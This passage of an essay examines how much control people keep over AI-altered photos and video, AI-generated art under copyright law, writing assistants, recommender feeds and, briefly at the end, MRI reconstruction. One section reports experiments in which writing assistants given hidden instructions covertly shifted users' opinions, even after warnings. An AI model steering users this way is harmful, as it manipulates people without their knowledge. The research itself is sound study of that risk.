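In September 2026, Apple (2026) introduced a Reference mode that provides something closer to a photographic negative. The main camera's sensor on the iPhone 18 Pro signs the data from every pixel, and Apple's servers develop the data into a reference image that the company calls unalterable. The owner can view this image beside the ordinary photograph. This is more useful in a dispute than a written history, because people can see what changed.

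However, the user has to choose Reference mode before taking the picture, and a passer-by who witnesses a shooting is unlikely to have done so. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that the feature was not available in China at launch, and that iPhone 18 Pro owners in the European Union could view reference images but not capture them.

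### A suspect's face and a disputed killing

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. The FBI published grainy pictures of a person it wanted to identify, and people online ran them through AI tools to make the face clearer. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of the sharpened images.

The tools had the same problem as the program that drew eight versions of one face. A small, blurred face could belong to many people, and a program that sharpens it draws only one possibility. A public appeal relies on people recognising a face, so a changed chin or hairline can lead someone to report an innocent neighbour who looks like the invented face, or to miss the right man. Google had foreseen this risk and switched off its zoom model for people, but anyone can still put the finished picture through another program.

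The FBI's own pictures remained available, and anyone could have compared them with the sharpened one, but few people had a reason to. Readers trust a post from a sheriff's office more than one from a stranger, and they assume that the police have checked a picture before publishing it.

Four months later, in January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the encounter. An AI-altered version of one frame, in which one of the agents had no head, spread online, and a US senator displayed it during a Senate speech.

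Anyone who looked closely could have spotted that error, yet the picture reached the Senate floor. Less obvious errors are more worrying. Much of the public dispute about the shooting concerned what Pretti had in his hands, and an object in a hand takes up few pixels in a frame from a shaky video. A program that sharpens such a frame could make a phone look like a gun, or a gun like a phone, with no visible fault. Obvious errors also do damage, because they give people an excuse to dismiss the genuine footage along with the altered frame.

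In both cases the person who sharpened the picture probably wanted to help others see better, and may have felt in full control of the result. But no viewer could check the added details against memory, as the owner of a family photograph can. The people with the most to lose, a wrongly identified man or a dead man's family, had no control over the picture.

### Why a judge excluded sharpened video

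The best-known court ruling on this kind of processing is *State v. Puloka* (2024), from King County, Washington. Joshua Puloka was charged with murder after a 2021 shooting outside a bar near Seattle killed three people, and he claimed self-defence. Someone had filmed part of the event on a phone, and Puloka's lawyers wanted to show the jury a version that a video editor had sharpened and smoothed with AI software from Topaz Labs.

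The prosecution objected, and a forensic video analyst testified on its behalf. In the enhanced version, the software had added about fifteen pixels for every one in the original recording. The analyst also found that it had changed shapes and colours.

Washington courts admit evidence from a new scientific technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. Puloka's expert could say that video producers commonly used such software, but Judge Leroy McCullough held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts and found no evidence that they accepted it. Making a film look good is a different aim from showing a jury what happened.

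McCullough also weighed how little anyone in court could learn about the software. The expert did not know what videos its developers had trained it on, or whether it used generative AI. McCullough wrote that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He concluded that the video would confuse the jury and muddle the eyewitness testimony, and that arguments about the software could become a trial within the trial.

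This resembles the failure of tracing in the weapon example, because no one person both understood how the software had produced the video and was ready to answer for it. The editor chose to use the software and was ready to answer for the result, but he did not understand how it had been produced. The software's developers may have understood that, but they had not vouched for this video.

A defender of Puloka's position could argue that a rule that keeps invented details away from juries can also deprive a defendant of evidence that might have helped him, since here the accused wanted the sharper video. That argument would be stronger if the software had been shown to recover real detail, but on the evidence before McCullough, nobody could separate what it had recovered from what it had made up. The ruling excluded only the enhanced version, so the jury could still see the original recording.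 The same reasoning could also allow enhanced video in a later case if forensic analysts had thoroughly tested the tool and accepted it.

Later developments have mostly concerned machine-generated evidence in general. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a financial expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculations. The New York judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should examine its reliability before admitting it. In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would apply the reliability standard for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, so that lawyers can't avoid the standard by presenting a program's output on its own. It would have changed little for Puloka, because his lawyers called an expert.

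Safeguards like these work best when somebody knows that a program has altered the evidence. In Puloka's case there were two files, and the prosecution could compare them. A witness who zooms in on a car with her phone may have only one, and she can honestly testify that she has not edited it. In the most serious example Masud and colleagues give, a picture straight from a camera shows a wrong but readable number plate and could serve as evidence against the owner of another car. To test that picture properly, an expert would need the version from before the AI step, which only the phone could have saved.

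## Who is the author of an AI-made picture

When a phone's software generates the fur on a distant deer, the photographer still chose where to stand and when to press the button. Someone who types "a deer at the edge of a wood" into an image generator makes neither choice, though she may spend days getting the picture she wants. Whether she is its author matters because copyright normally belongs first to the author, and anyone may copy and sell a picture that has no copyright.

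In the United States, copyright begins when someone creates a work, but the owner generally has to register the work with the US Copyright Office before suing someone for copying it. The Office's examiners have therefore had to decide early how much control over a picture makes a person its author.

### Jason Allen's opera picture

In 2022 Jason Allen won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an opera scene with women in Victorian dresses. He made it with Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions, known as prompts, into pictures. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports his claim that the work took more than 100 hours.

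The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its main brief in the lawsuit that followed, describes how Allen worked. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He used a "variations" feature, which makes four more pictures similar in style and composition to a chosen one. Once he found a picture acceptable, he enlarged it, corrected flaws and cosmetic details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another AI program.

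Allen's application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI, but the Office found out because the picture had made the national news. An examiner asked for the prompts. Allen would only describe them in general terms, and his side compared revealing them to explaining a magic trick. The examiner agreed that he had added creative work and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the rest in a brief statement. Allen refused because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. After the Office turned him down twice more, he sued in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

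### What *Thaler v. Perlmutter* settled

Another applicant, Stephen Thaler, had already tried to register a picture whose only listed author was the Creativity Machine, a system he had built. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The court reasoned that many provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights can pass to a widow or grandchildren.

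Thaler also argued that he himself was the author because he had made and used the machine. The court did not consider this argument because he had given it up in his dealings with the Office. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) explains that the court also declined to say how much a machine may contribute to a person's work before that person stops being the author.

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Its refusal left the ruling in force but did not endorse the reasoning or settle Allen's question. If *Thaler* is right, a Midjourney picture has either a human author or none.

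### Why the Copyright Office treats prompts as ideas

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. An artist may paint an opera in space even if someone else already has, but may not copy the earlier painting without permission. The Supreme Court has described an author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression", and the Copyright Office argues that Midjourney did this rather than Allen.

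The U.S. Copyright Office set out its general position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), the report concludes that prompts alone are not enough for copyright because they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". Copyright can still cover a person's own expression when it remains visible in the output, and creative changes or arrangements made afterwards.

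Older cases about commissioned work support this view. In one, a builder gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings, but the court held that he was not their author. In another, a man assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in detail as it combined them. He could be an author because the printer only had to transcribe what he had already worked out. The U.S. Copyright Office compares Allen to the builder. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style likewise leaves the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure to the machine.

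In its instructions to users, Midjourney advised them to write short, simple prompts and warned that anything they left out would be random. A request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. In the court record, a prompt for a happy-looking white bunny with low ears produced four pictures. Several of the rabbits hold their ears up, one has only a single ear, and not all of them look happy.

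Allen's 624 attempts do little to support his claim to authorship, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not earn copyright. The Copyright Office even treats the number as evidence against him, reasoning that a person with real control over the picture would not have needed so many tries. That inference is weak, since novelists and painters also discard hundreds of versions, often because they only discover what they want by seeing versions they dislike.

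If effort doesn't matter to authorship, making a picture quickly shouldn't rule it out. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* describes a dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that a young Indonesian man made in 15 minutes with seven prompts. Steve Stein, a lawyer who defends the human authorship of such characters, told WVPE (2026) that a drawing he made in 30 seconds could be copyrighted. That is true, but he would have decided where every line in the drawing went.

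Stein has a better point about the character's meaning. Tung Tung looks like a wooden stick but is a kentongan, an Indonesian drum that people use during Ramadan to wake their neighbours for the meal before the fast. The idea of making that drum into a character didn't come from the generator. The Office would probably still call this a good idea and ask who decided what the drum's face looked like.

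Choosing a picture does not make someone its author either, according to the Office. An art collector who rejects several paintings before accepting one hasn't painted it. Selecting pictures can earn copyright when it produces a further work, as it did for Kristina Kashtanova, who illustrated the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* with Midjourney. The Office registered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the pictures, but not the individual pictures.

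The Office never saw Allen's prompts, so it based its conclusions about his control on his general description, Midjourney's instructions and pictures made by other people. Allen is largely responsible for this gap in the evidence. Detailed prompts that matched the finished scene would have been his best reply.

### Cameras, luck and Oscar Wilde

Allen mainly argues that photographers also leave much of the work to a machine. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a lithographic company copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde and argued that a photograph was only a mechanical reproduction. The Supreme Court sided with Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, and arranged the light and shade to give visible form to his own conception.

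Allen says he did the same with words. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarises his motion, in which he relies on the very low level of creativity that the law requires and accuses the Office of trying to "police a creator's methods". He had chosen the subject, tone, colours, style and era. He points out that photographers keep their copyright even when they get a good picture by luck. According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, he also argues that courts have never denied a photographer copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over the result.

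Allen also cites a 1951 case about mezzotints, prints made from engraved metal plates. The court remarked that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental result as his own. Allen argues that he may likewise adopt what Midjourney produced by chance. The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the engraver's slip was still the engraver's own work, whereas Allen wants to adopt something he did not make. Allen concedes in his motion that picking up a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

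The Office accepts *Sarony* but reads it as protecting only the photographer's own decisions. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, a court held that a photographer who had copyright in his picture of a father and daughter had no rights in their piggyback pose, their clothing or the church behind them, because he had not created those parts of the scene.

This limits how much the analogy helps Allen, but doesn't defeat it. He could accept equally narrow protection, which would stop people from copying his exact picture but let them make their own pictures of space operas. Photographers get at least that much, even for pictures that took very little thought. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that copyright protects a picture of a sudden arrest, snapped without thought on a phone's default settings, but not an image for a graphic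 novel that took hundreds of prompts. The paper attributes this to courts becoming lax about photographs, often assuming that any photograph qualifies. If so, consistency might require stricter treatment of snapshots, which would not help Allen.

### One prompt, twelve pitchers

We can test both arguments on an example from the court record. Someone gave Midjourney the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a pale green glaze) and got twelve pictures. All show a green, owl-shaped ceramic pitcher, but the form of the pitcher, the shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes vary. Suppose the user keeps the seventh.

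The Office's argument fits this case well. The user supplied the idea that the twelve pictures have in common. Midjourney's model and the random noise it starts from produced everything that distinguishes the seventh from the other eleven. If a photographer put a real pitcher on a table and pressed the button twelve times, she would get nearly identical pictures, all with the angle, framing and light she had set up, as Sarony did for Wilde.

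But variation between pictures can't be enough to rule out authorship. If a photographer in a street market shot a burst of twelve frames as a customer dropped a pitcher, the pictures would differ a great deal through no decision of hers, and she would still be the author of the one she kept. She chose where to point the camera and when to start shooting, and both choices are visible in that frame. The person who typed three words and liked the seventh pitcher made no comparable choice about it.

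Repeatability doesn't prove authorship either. If Midjourney always began with the same noise, the same three words would produce the same pitcher every time, but the user would have no more control over the owl's eyes. The Office acknowledges that randomness does not by itself prevent registration, and treats it as a sign of how much of the picture the system determines.

Allen looked at far more than twelve pictures. His 624 prompts, at four pictures each, would have given him 2,496 to choose from, and someone who rejects enough pictures can get many details right by luck. Suppose that each detail he cares about comes out as he wants it half the time, independently of the others. The chance that one picture has all *n* details right is then:

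(1/2)ⁿ

| Details that must be right | Chance in any one picture | Expected number of such pictures in 2,496 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 78 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 2.4 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 0.002 |

On these assumptions, choosing among finished pictures could settle about ten details. Ten is only a rough guide, because real details aren't independent coin tosses and Allen improved his odds by refining his prompts. Still, an opera scene has many more details, and each extra one would double the number of pictures he needed. The Office notes that he never claimed to have specified the number of people, the colours of the dresses or the positions of the light sources.

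If a user can keep what is already right while working on the rest, each detail takes two tries on average, so twenty details take about forty pictures instead of a million. Midjourney's variations feature partly allowed this, because the new pictures kept the style and composition of the one Allen had chosen. The Office's own brief describes this feature, so the Office overstates its case when it writes that he could only accept an entire image or reject it and try again.

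Such steering may not amount to authorship. An artist who planted a wildflower garden in Chicago also influenced how it grew, but an appeals court held that he had no copyright in it because its form came from nature.

### Two conditions that choosing does not both meet

The tracking condition helps to explain why choosing a picture can feel like making it. The two parts of Nozick's test for knowledge can be adapted to pictures:

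- if the creator had not wanted this detail, the picture would not have it;
- if the creator had wanted a different detail, the picture would have that one.

Selection can satisfy the first part for anything the creator notices. If Allen had disliked the light in his opera hall, he would have thrown the picture away. But he could not count on satisfying the second part. If he had wanted the light to come from the left, he could have asked for it, with no guarantee of getting it, or kept generating pictures until one had it. The owl's eyes are a clearer case, because the user may have had no wish about them until she saw them.

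Approval can satisfy the first part alone, but authorship of a detail also seems to require something like the second. By that measure, Allen has a fair claim to the broad conception of his picture, such as an opera performed in Victorian dress, but a weak claim to the way the folds of a particular dress fall. Copyright law doesn't help him, because it gives the least protection to the broad conception, which is the part he controlled best.

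The second part is too strict if it applies to every detail, since it would disqualify most photographers. The woman in the street market, for example, couldn't have made the pitcher fall differently. It makes more sense to apply the requirement to some substantial part of what distinguishes the picture from others of the same subject. Her framing meets that test, because if she had wanted the customer at the edge of the frame, she would have turned the camera.

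As Cao argued, a creator's wishes can also change while she works. She may notice an owl's unexpected amber eye and decide to build the whole picture around it. But if the next prompt produces a different owl, her discovery affects only that one picture.

Tracing, which depends on understanding and accountability, is easier to satisfy. After hundreds of prompts, Allen probably knew how Midjourney responds about as well as many photographers know their lenses, and he has been eager to put his name to the picture. This may make him answerable for publishing it, but that alone doesn't make him its author, since a newspaper editor is also answerable for publishing photographs that other people took.

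A hundred hours of work could easily give someone a strong sense of authorship. This feeling is a form of perceived control, and it can come from effort or from rejecting unsuitable images, as well as from deciding what the picture contains. Allen's sincere belief that the whole picture is his is therefore evidence of how he experienced the work, but weak evidence of how much he decided.

### Editing tools and a photographed sunset

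The Office expressly limits its argument to the technology that Allen used. It notes in its brief that models released since early 2025 let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. A user of such a tool can ask for amber eyes without changing the rest of the owl, then change the handle and the light. If the edits work, the picture matches what she wanted on each of these points. She may still have chosen only a few details out of hundreds, but the claim that prompts cannot control expression no longer fits what she did.

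The US Copyright Office says it has registered thousands of works made partly with AI, up from the hundreds it reported in January 2025. These registrations cover the human contribution, so a user who edits carefully may still have to say which parts are hers.

Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building, fed the photograph into an AI program and asked for it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, according to IP & Media Law Updates. The US Copyright Office repeatedly refused to register the result, reasoning that the AI had generated its expressive elements. Sahni's company sued in California in May 2026.

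Sahni's claim looks stronger than Allen's because his own photograph determined much of the picture. If he had stood further to the left, the building would have been in a different place in the finished image. IP & Media Law Updates asks what he would have to disclaim, since he took the photograph and chose the style. He could plausibly disclaim the brushwork, because a style is only an idea and the program decided how each stroke would look. But the strokes follow the outlines of his building, so the two contributions are hard to separate. Phone pictures with AI-generated detail raise the same problem on a smaller scale, such as when the owner photographs a deer and the phone generates the detail in its fur.

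The Colorado court had both sides' arguments by early 2026, but Romano Law described Allen's case as undecided in July, and reports from August also treated it as pending. Allen's suit challenges an agency decision, so the judge has to decide whether the Office acted arbitrarily or contrary to law on the evidence it had. That doesn't require deciding who the author was, as a court would in a dispute between two artists. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the judge should let it reconsider the application rather than order registration.

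### Prompting under Chinese and European law

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a person who makes a picture by prompting an image generator can count as its author. A man surnamed Li had made a portrait of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, and a blogger used the picture without permission to illustrate a poem. The court found that Li's prompts, his settings and the adjustments he made after seeing the first results reflected his aesthetic choices and personal judgement. It ordered the blogger to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

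Li's process resembled Allen's, so the outcomes differed mostly because of the legal test. The Beijing court looked for signs of Li's judgement in the process and the result, whereas the US Copyright Office asks who determined the expression. Li could also adjust the program's settings one at a time and see what changed, which gave him a better claim to control than someone who only rewrites a prompt.

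European Union copyright law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation and to reflect free and creative choices. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to a school portrait in the *Painer* case of 2011. It held that a portrait photographer can make such choices when she sets the pose and lighting, frames the picture and develops the print, and so give the work a personal touch. Someone using an image generator might meet the test through a sufficiently personal series of edits. A user who typed three words and picked the seventh of twelve generated pitchers would have much less chance, because she did not make the choices that gave that pitcher its character.

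Britain's 1988 copyright act separated ownership from creative control. When a computer-generated work had no human author in the usual sense, the act treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for it as the author. Under a similar rule, Allen could own his picture without showing that he controlled details such as the lighting.

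## Writing suggestions and feed settings that users may refuse

Someone who writes a post with an AI assistant can refuse every suggestion and change any word before she publishes. She seems to have far more control than someone who prompts an image generator, but experiments since 2023 suggest that she has less than she thinks, because the suggestions also affect the sentences she writes herself. People who use video feeds can also refuse videos by pressing a button such as "Not interested", but they often can't tell whether the button does anything.

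### How an assistant finishes a sentence

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. When a writer pauses, an assistant such as Gmail's Smart Compose sends her text to a model and shows the predicted continuation in grey after her cursor. She can press a key to accept it or keep typing until it disappears.

The model may also receive instructions that the writer never sees. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) used such instructions to build a writing assistant that favored one side of a debate. Their server placed a hidden request before each participant's text to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. When a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model tended to continue her argument, so the researchers added a second hidden request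 just before her latest sentence. After that, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended view.

In the experiment, 1,506 American participants each wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third worked alone, a third had the favourable assistant and a third had the critical one. Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those working alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

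The effect was clear even among participants who spent four to six minutes on their posts. It was larger among those who wrote quickly, perhaps because some paid participants accepted whatever was suggested to finish sooner. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

The assistants also affected participants' stated opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the opposite direction.

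### Warnings that did not help

Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the task because they worried that people would stick to a view they had just stated. In a follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants and measured opinions before the task in the second.

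*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools with an assistant that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote alone. A third group read the same arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

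About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and the shift appeared among them too. They chose to accept nothing, so they are not a random sample, but the result casts doubt on whether refusing suggestions protects people.

In the second experiment, participants gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Some participants learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

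Few people noticed the influence without being told. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of participants whose assistant shared their view thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them. Only about a fifth of the latter group believed the assistant had affected their argument.

Warnings may work better when a program argues openly than when it suggests text. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as biased. One possible reason is that people can dismiss an opponent's argument, but a suggested phrase in grey at the end of their own sentence doesn't look like one.

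The researchers deliberately made the bias strong, so this evidence is about what a biased assistant can do and does not show how biased ordinary assistants are. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts for months or grows with daily use.

### Why writers felt in control

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence works. They had 19 people write with an opinionated assistant, then replayed each session on screen and asked the writers what they had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

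People normally start writing by searching their memory for something to say. In these sessions, a suggestion often appeared first, and the writers considered whether they agreed with it instead. Many accepted a sentence because it wasn't wrong, then added an example from their own lives, which made the idea feel like theirs. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but wrote about fake news and harassment because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". Even writers who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it in their next sentence.

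Participants still felt fully in control because they could always delete or edit the suggestions. When asked whether the assistant had influenced them, one said no, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Others grew less careful over time. One read the first four suggestions in full, then began accepting them without reading to the end of the sentence. People who approve an AI agent's actions can develop the same habit.

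The session records fit these accounts. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of including that topic in their essay, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. Part of this association probably arises because the assistant continues what a writer has already begun, so someone writing about addiction will see suggestions about addiction. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

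These writers could reject suggestions, and they would not have kept a sentence they strongly disagreed with. But if the same person had been randomly assigned the other assistant, she would probably have written a noticeably different post, even though she and her reasons were the same. As Bhat and colleagues point out, participants could choose which suggestions to accept but not which ideas they saw.

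Influence alone does not remove control. A friend or a newspaper can also change what someone writes, and a suggestion may remind her of a good argument she would have wanted to include. But she usually knows what her friend tends to think, and she can ask someone else. The participants did not know that their assistant favored one side unless they were told, and those who were told still shifted.

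### The same phrases for everyone

A writing assistant can make people write more alike even without a deliberate slant. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour any culture.

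Participants accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw, but accepted text made up about 53% of the average Indian participant's essay and 42% of the average American's. People can refuse most suggestions and still submit a text that is about half AI-written, because new suggestions keep appearing.

The first food the assistant suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they really liked, but the details in their essays still changed. Those who described Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those who used AI tended to write about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

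Agarwal and colleagues measured the change by training a simple program to guess whether an essay's writer was Indian or American. The program was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without AI and 83.5% for those written with it. For the leave requests, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Corrections to Indian writers' grammar do not explain the drop, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries. Indian writing moved towards American style more than the reverse, though both shifts were small.

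No writer could have noticed this by checking her own essay, just as the professor in Baum and colleagues' example could not see from one declined meeting that her agent was turning students away. Each writer may have benefited. In its review of earlier research, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another, though it calls the support from controlled studies partial.

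AI editing can change the meaning of a finished draft, even though the writer has already decided what she thinks. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments. The models changed the meaning significantly, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. The "grammar" edit swapped benefits and drawbacks and dropped the "perhaps".

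A student could refuse that edit, but only after comparing the two versions closely, which is work people often use such tools to avoid. In a separate experiment with 100 people, Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users of AI produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side on whether money leads to happiness. These users also said more often that the result was less creative and not in their own voice. However, participants chose how much to use the AI, so the heavy users may already have differed from the others.

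### Do the feedback buttons work?

A recommender system ranks videos by how likely a user is to watch or enjoy them. It learns from explicit signals, such as pressing "like" or "Not interested", and from implicit ones, such as how long the user watches before scrolling on. Users constantly send implicit signals without meaning to, so these can conflict with the explicit ones.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, a 2022 report by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers. The researchers used human judgements and a program that measured similarity to check whether YouTube then recommended videos like the ones volunteers had rejected.

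| What the user did | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Chose "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removed the video from the watch history | 29% |
| Pressed "Dislike" | 12% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 11% |

One user removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the next three months, YouTube kept recommending videos about other people's medical mishaps, including one about a man who drank glowsticks.

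The Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* quotes a YouTube spokeswoman's reply that the controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to part of the test, since someone who rejects one video may still want others like it. But it also means that YouTube decided what "Not interested" covers and left users to find out by trial and error.

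A newer test of TikTok gives a more favourable result. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts and found a way to copy one account's viewing history to others. This let them give accounts with the same history different signals and compare the feeds, which is close to a direct test of tracking.

They first trained accounts on cooking videos and then tried three ways of continuing. Accounts that kept watching cooking videos got about 61 of them in every 200 videos. Accounts that skipped them got 32, and accounts that marked each one "Not interested" got about 10, no more than an account with no history. Across fifteen further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five.

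The button works, but TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, where many people will never find it. A topic could also return if an account started watching it again. Among accounts that had skipped the topic, this happened in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It happened less often among accounts that had used the button.

Someone trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video because it is tempting and still wish she had never seen it. When she watches such videos again, TikTok may see this as good service, but the feed is responding to her immediate wish to watch the clip and working against her longer-term plan to stop. An explicit signal is her best way of telling the system about that plan, so it matters that the button is easy to find and that its effect lasts.

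### Settings that do nothing

People may need little real influence over a system to feel better about it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports two experiments in which people forecast students' test results and chose whether to rely on a statistical model. They were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts. A limit of two percentile points, which allows a forecast of 60 to move only to between 58 and 62, worked about as well as a limit of ten. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process.

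In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues studied settings for a social media feed. Some participants had settings that worked, and others had settings that changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't turn out as they expected, they often blamed themselves.

Product designers can reasonably conclude from these results that people like adjustable systems and will use them more. That may be worthwhile, particularly if the model forecasts better than its users. But the results can't show that users influence what they get, because satisfaction rose even where the researchers had made sure that the settings gave users no influence. Measuring influence requires changing a setting, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the result changes in the intended way, as Kaplan and colleagues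 did with their copied accounts.

People can also underestimate their control. According to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*, 39.3% of the people Mozilla surveyed thought YouTube's controls had no effect, though the most effective control prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations.

### What people may reasonably hand over

People don't want to shape every outcome. A person who asks for two weeks' leave mainly wants the leave, and if a standard email gets it, the assistant has served her reason for writing even though she didn't choose the words. By this argument, the sharp loss of national style in the leave requests matters little, because few people use such emails to express themselves. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* likewise suggests that autocomplete's influence may not matter much in simple emails but does when people discuss social issues.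 Someone who opens a video feed to relax after work may also be glad not to choose anything.

Scott Robbins, who listed the ambiguities of "meaningful human control", largely accepts that people must decide this for themselves. But in *Beyond convenience* (2024), he argues that they should keep some friction, meaning effort that a machine could have spared them, in three kinds of activity. The first kind builds skills, which is why schools have children do sums without a calculator. The second is part of a good life, and people may give it up only because they fear being left behind. In the third, people need to have done the work themselves to feel that the result is theirs.

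This is a sensible guide for the leave request. An adult who has written dozens of them loses little by delegating the next one, but a teenager may still need practice putting a request into words. The guide works less well when people misjudge what they are delegating. A writer who turns on suggestions to save typing may also hand over part of the choice of what to write about, while saving little time. In the 2023 sessions, participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent so much time reading suggestions.

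Bhat and colleagues propose that writing assistants complete a sentence at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear. Suggestions that could change her topic or stance would appear in a sidebar, with alternatives. The researchers have not tested whether this design reduces the suggestions' influence on writers. Until someone does, a person who wants to work out what she thinks about the death penalty can write her first draft with suggestions switched off.

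## Medical scans that AI rebuilds and reads

A writer can turn off suggestions for a first draft, but a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical scans, may not be able to turn off the software that processes a scan. One program may have rebuilt the scan before she sees it, and another may have marked a suspected tumour on it. An error by either program can leave a cancer untreated or send a healthy person for a biopsy.

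### How software completes a faster scan

An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make hydrogen in the body give off a weak signal. Each measurement covers a whole slice of the body rather than a single point, and captures how strongly a pattern of stripes with a certain width and direction appears in that slice. Broad stripes carry the overall shapes, and narrow ones carry edges and fine detail. Once the scanner has measured enough patterns, a standard calculation adds them up into an image.

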